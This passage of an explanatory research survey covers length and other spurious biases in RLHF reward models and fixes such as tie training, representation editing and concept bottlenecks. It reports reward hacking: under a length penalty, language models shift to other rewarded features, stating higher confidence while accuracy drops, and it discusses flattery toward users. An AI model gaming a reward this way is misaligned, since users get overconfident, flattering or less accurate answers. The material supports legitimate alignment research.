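Here m is the average difference in a feature between the winner and the loser, and ρ is the correlation between the differences in length and correctness. The approximation holds when the weights are small. In the example, ρ is 0.8. With six correct choices among the ten conflicting pairs, m_length is 0.52 and m_correct is 0.56, which gives length a weight of 0.40, close to the exact 0.49. A million pairs with the same averages would give the same weight.

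Under the theorem, such data "generically" give a spurious feature some weight, but there is an important exception. If raters ignore length and pick the correct answer in eight of the ten conflicting pairs, m_length is 0.48 and m_correct is 0.60. Since 0.8 × 0.60 is also 0.48, the weight of length is exactly zero. The proof therefore applies when raters' choices depart from the formula in some way that unlimited data would not average out, and not to all careful raters. Real choices probably do depart from it in this way, and large neural networks do not simply add up fixed features.

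Experiments support the claim that adding more data with the same spurious correlation does not stop a model from relying on it. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes a neural network whose accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25 per cent even as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70 per cent with 32,000 pairs.

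They also trained a small language model to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. In training, irrelevant details such as the street number and the size of the lobby correlated almost perfectly with quality.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
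| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie made up 30 per cent of the data, so the difference between 77 and 87 per cent comes from the contrast within the ties, not from extra training. But the researchers generated the hotels and knew which details were irrelevant. They have not yet tested the method on length or flattery in real preference data.

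### Finding ties and choosing among them

For real ties, someone has to judge that two answers are equally good, and an irrelevant feature can sway that judgement too. If raters like padding, they may call a padded answer equal to a better plain one. In a discussion under the post, its authors accept that tie training cannot take a model beyond the best judgement available. Tie training can still reduce reliance on whatever sways a hasty judge if a more careful judge picks the ties.

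One suggestion is to let raters mark answers as about equally good. Some companies appear to do this already, but then throw the ties away. A language model could also change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, with people or models verifying the result. An alternative is to collect pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one. These pairs reduce the weight given to length faster than ties do, but the developer has to know that length is the problem, and too many of them can make the model averse to long answers.

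Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask which ties to use when training on all of them would cost too much. A tie pushes the weights in proportion to

½ × tanh( g / 2 )

where g is the gap between the scores that the model already gives to the two answers, and tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With a gap of 0.1 the push is 0.025, and with a gap of 2 it is 0.38. If the model is already indifferent, the tie has no effect.

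The simpler of their two selection rules therefore scores every tie with a model trained on the ordinary pairs and keeps the ties with the largest score gaps. The other rule also estimates whether training on a tie would reduce the model's overall reliance on spurious features after the ordinary pairs have shifted the weights back. This second rule requires far more computation and did no better in the tests on language models.

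On the hotel task, 500 ties with large gaps gave 92.1 per cent accuracy under a reversed correlation, compared with 74.6 per cent for 500 random ties. On a second task, where the preferred answer was always the safe one and usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 per cent. The advantage of choosing ties with large gaps shrank as the selection approached the whole pool of ties.

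The researchers made the ties themselves by swapping irrelevant details or deleting emojis, and they leave open how to build reliable ties from natural data. Selection could make unreliable ties more harmful, because if some pairs in the pool are not really equal, a good model will correctly score their answers far apart, and the rule will pick those pairs first.

Balancing average style without ties achieves less. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cancels the average difference in style between chosen and rejected answers, but acknowledges that the model can still learn to give weight to style if style correlates with factual accuracy across the pairs.

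### Correcting the score for length

Developers who cannot change the data can change the reward. The simplest correction is a penalty:

corrected reward = reward − λ × length

The developer sets λ by hand or estimates it by regressing the reward on length and other features. ODIN, a 2024 method by Lichang Chen and colleagues, instead separates length from quality within the reward model.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, make the correction inside a finished reward model. Before the model computes a score, it turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists over verbose correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove it:

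corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far an answer lies along that direction. The model computes its score from what remains.

The study tested five reward models on school mathematics, where a program can pad a correct answer from about 171 words to 477 without making it wrong. A good reward model should prefer the correct answer to a wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. An older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded, and several newer models preferred it less often. Removing the direction that captures length reduced both errors without lowering accuracy on concise answers. The method also worked for hedged wording and for the position of an answer. It worked poorly for flattery and for a preference for the style of particular language models, which no single direction seems to capture.

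A correction can also reduce length bias across a set of prompts but increase it among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and reward and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. But that figure pools answers to all prompts, from requests for a single fact to requests for a week's itinerary, while RLHF compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On mathematics problems, the same four favoured longer answers more strongly than before.

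### Named concepts and editable statements

A reward model that shows its reasons would let developers decide which ones to keep. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, calculate the reward from ten named concepts, including correctness, readability, safety and verbosity:

r(x, y) = Σ w_k(x) × c_k(x, y)

The term c_k is the degree to which answer y shows concept k, and w_k is how much that concept counts for prompt x. If verbosity had a large positive weight on a request for one sentence, a developer could see this and set the weight to zero for that request, while keeping it unchanged for a request for a detailed explanation.

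The experiments do not test such edits. They show that the model learns the concepts faster if it selects the most informative concept labels to collect, with about the same accuracy on preferences. The labels came from GPT-4o, a language model, rather than people. Concept names also offer limited protection. If whoever labels "helpfulness" is swayed by length, length will affect the reward through the helpfulness concept, and removing the verbosity concept will not remove that effect.

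Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct a model's conclusions about their choices. They give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably cared about small classes, but nothing in an ordinary preference model rules out a liking for names early in the alphabet.

Their program first asks a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs. It condenses the reasons into about ten dimensions, such as the emotional depth of a film, and finds a direction for each in the numerical representation of the options. Alphabetical order is unlikely to be among these dimensions, because few people would offer it as a reason. After each choice, the program shows the person what it would infer, on a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The person can accept each inference, delete it, or move it along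 the scale.

The edits give a target weight t_k for each dimension. The program then chooses the weights w that minimise

−Σ log P(the person's choices) + (λ/2) Σ w_k² + (μ/2) Σ ( w_k − t_k )²

The first term fits the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the person said. The constant μ sets how much influence the edits have.

In experiments with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices. People's edits could improve the predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes. This is good evidence that people can supply useful corrections, consistent with Morris and colleagues' finding that people know fairly well how much weight they give to different factors.

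However, predicting choices is a different goal from removing spurious features, and showing people the program's inferences risks double use of data. The dimensions also covered much less of the variation between chatbot answers (6 per cent) than between films, wines or moral dilemmas (14 to 17 per cent), which means that many differences between answers would never appear on the screen.

### Does the pressure move elsewhere?

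According to Lamparth and colleagues, all the corrections for length share a weakness. Training still pushes the language model towards whatever earns a high reward, so if the developer removes one irrelevant feature from the reward, the model may exploit another that correlates with it. They call this reward bias substitution.

It requires irrelevant features that correlate with one another and that carry some information about quality, so that the reward model has learned to use them. It also requires a difference between the answers on which developers test the correction and the answers that the language model writes during training. Lamparth and colleagues classify the results by what happens to the trained model:

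| | True quality rises | True quality falls |
|---|---|---|
| No other irrelevant feature changes | Successful correction | Overcorrection |
| Another irrelevant feature changes | Success with a side effect | Bias substitution |

They prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish these outcomes, even one that uses the true reward. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers fixed, and changes the outcome by changing only the language model at the start of training.

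The formula for RLHF that Shapira and colleagues use helps explain why. Suppose a correction subtracts λ × length from the reward. If training pushes only gently, the correction changes the average of any other feature f by about

−β × λ × Cov( f, length )

where β is the strength of the push, and the covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers to a prompt. If that model's shorter answers tend to sound more confident, the covariance is negative and a length penalty raises confidence. If its longer answers tend to be more accurate, the penalty lowers accuracy. Another model's answers may have different covariances, so a test on them can miss both effects.

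Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a 3-billion-parameter language model with one of the Skywork reward models. They trained it four times with no length penalty and four times at each of two penalty strengths.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
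| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, without changing accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A developer who checked only those two results would have considered the correction a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

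The length penalty made the answers worse, but the cause of the rise in confidence is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to the reward model's preference for confidence. But hedges take up words, so a model penalised for length might drop them even if confidence did not affect the reward model's scores. The formula above allows for this, since it does not include how the reward model scores f. Repeating the experiment after removing the preference for confidence from the reward model would help distinguish the two explanations.

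Penalizing length did not change every feature correlated with it. The training experiment found no significant change in flattery. An increase might have been expected because, in a separate analysis of 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections. With five of them, the trained model's true quality fell in at least one setting, though two of these drops appeared only when the team repeated the tests. For another twelve, researchers reported that the trained model improved but did not track enough other features to rule out a side effect. For the remaining 13, researchers did not measure the trained model's true quality. Researchers have rarely looked for substitution, so the survey cannot show how often it happens.

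### Possible answers to the objection

Developers can respond by correcting several features together. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* proposes a reward model that ignores a group of irrelevant features, and Fein and colleagues' method can remove several directions at once. Lamparth and colleagues agree that this can help, but only if developers test the trained model's own answers. Even then, the test covers only the features developers have listed.

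Tie training works without a list of known spurious features, because each tie reduces the weight of every irrelevant feature in which the two answers differ. If a varied set of ties included answers that differed in both length and confidence, training would reduce reliance on both. Ties between answers that differed only in length would not reduce reliance on confidence.

Tie training is a promising answer, but it was not presented as one, and the hotel experiments measured accuracy without checking whether the model had learned a new irrelevant feature. Ties would also not prevent side effects of brevity itself, such as dropped hedges. A direct test would repeat the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues with ties instead of the length penalty, then measure confidence and factual accuracy.

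Until such tests exist, Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two different language models against the corrected reward. A version that takes less compute has each model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest corrected reward. In both versions, developers should report changes in length, confidence and flattery along with correctness.

### When people want a long answer

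Even if no other feature takes its place, removing the influence of length has a drawback, because some people ask for detail. A length penalty lowers the score of an explanation with 200 useful extra words as much as it lowers the score of an answer with 200 words of padding.

Curating training data to remove a preference for verbosity can overcorrect. The developers of the newer reward models in the study by Fein and colleagues had done this, and some of the models came to prefer a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. These included models from the Skywork series, which did very well on the style benchmark. Bu and colleagues also observed that existing corrections often go too far and make the results worse.

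The evidence from mathematics is limited because nobody had asked for the longer solutions. To measure the harm when users do want length, a developer could have the reward model score the same short and long answers to each question twice, once with a request for one sentence and once with a request for a full explanation. If training had only removed the model's preference for length, it should favor the same answer both times.

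The same two answers may be equally good for one prompt and not for another, so whether they are labeled a tie can depend on the request. But the model must be able to learn that difference. If it has a single weight for length, as in the worked example, ties from prompts where length does not matter would lower that weight for every prompt, including those that ask for detail.
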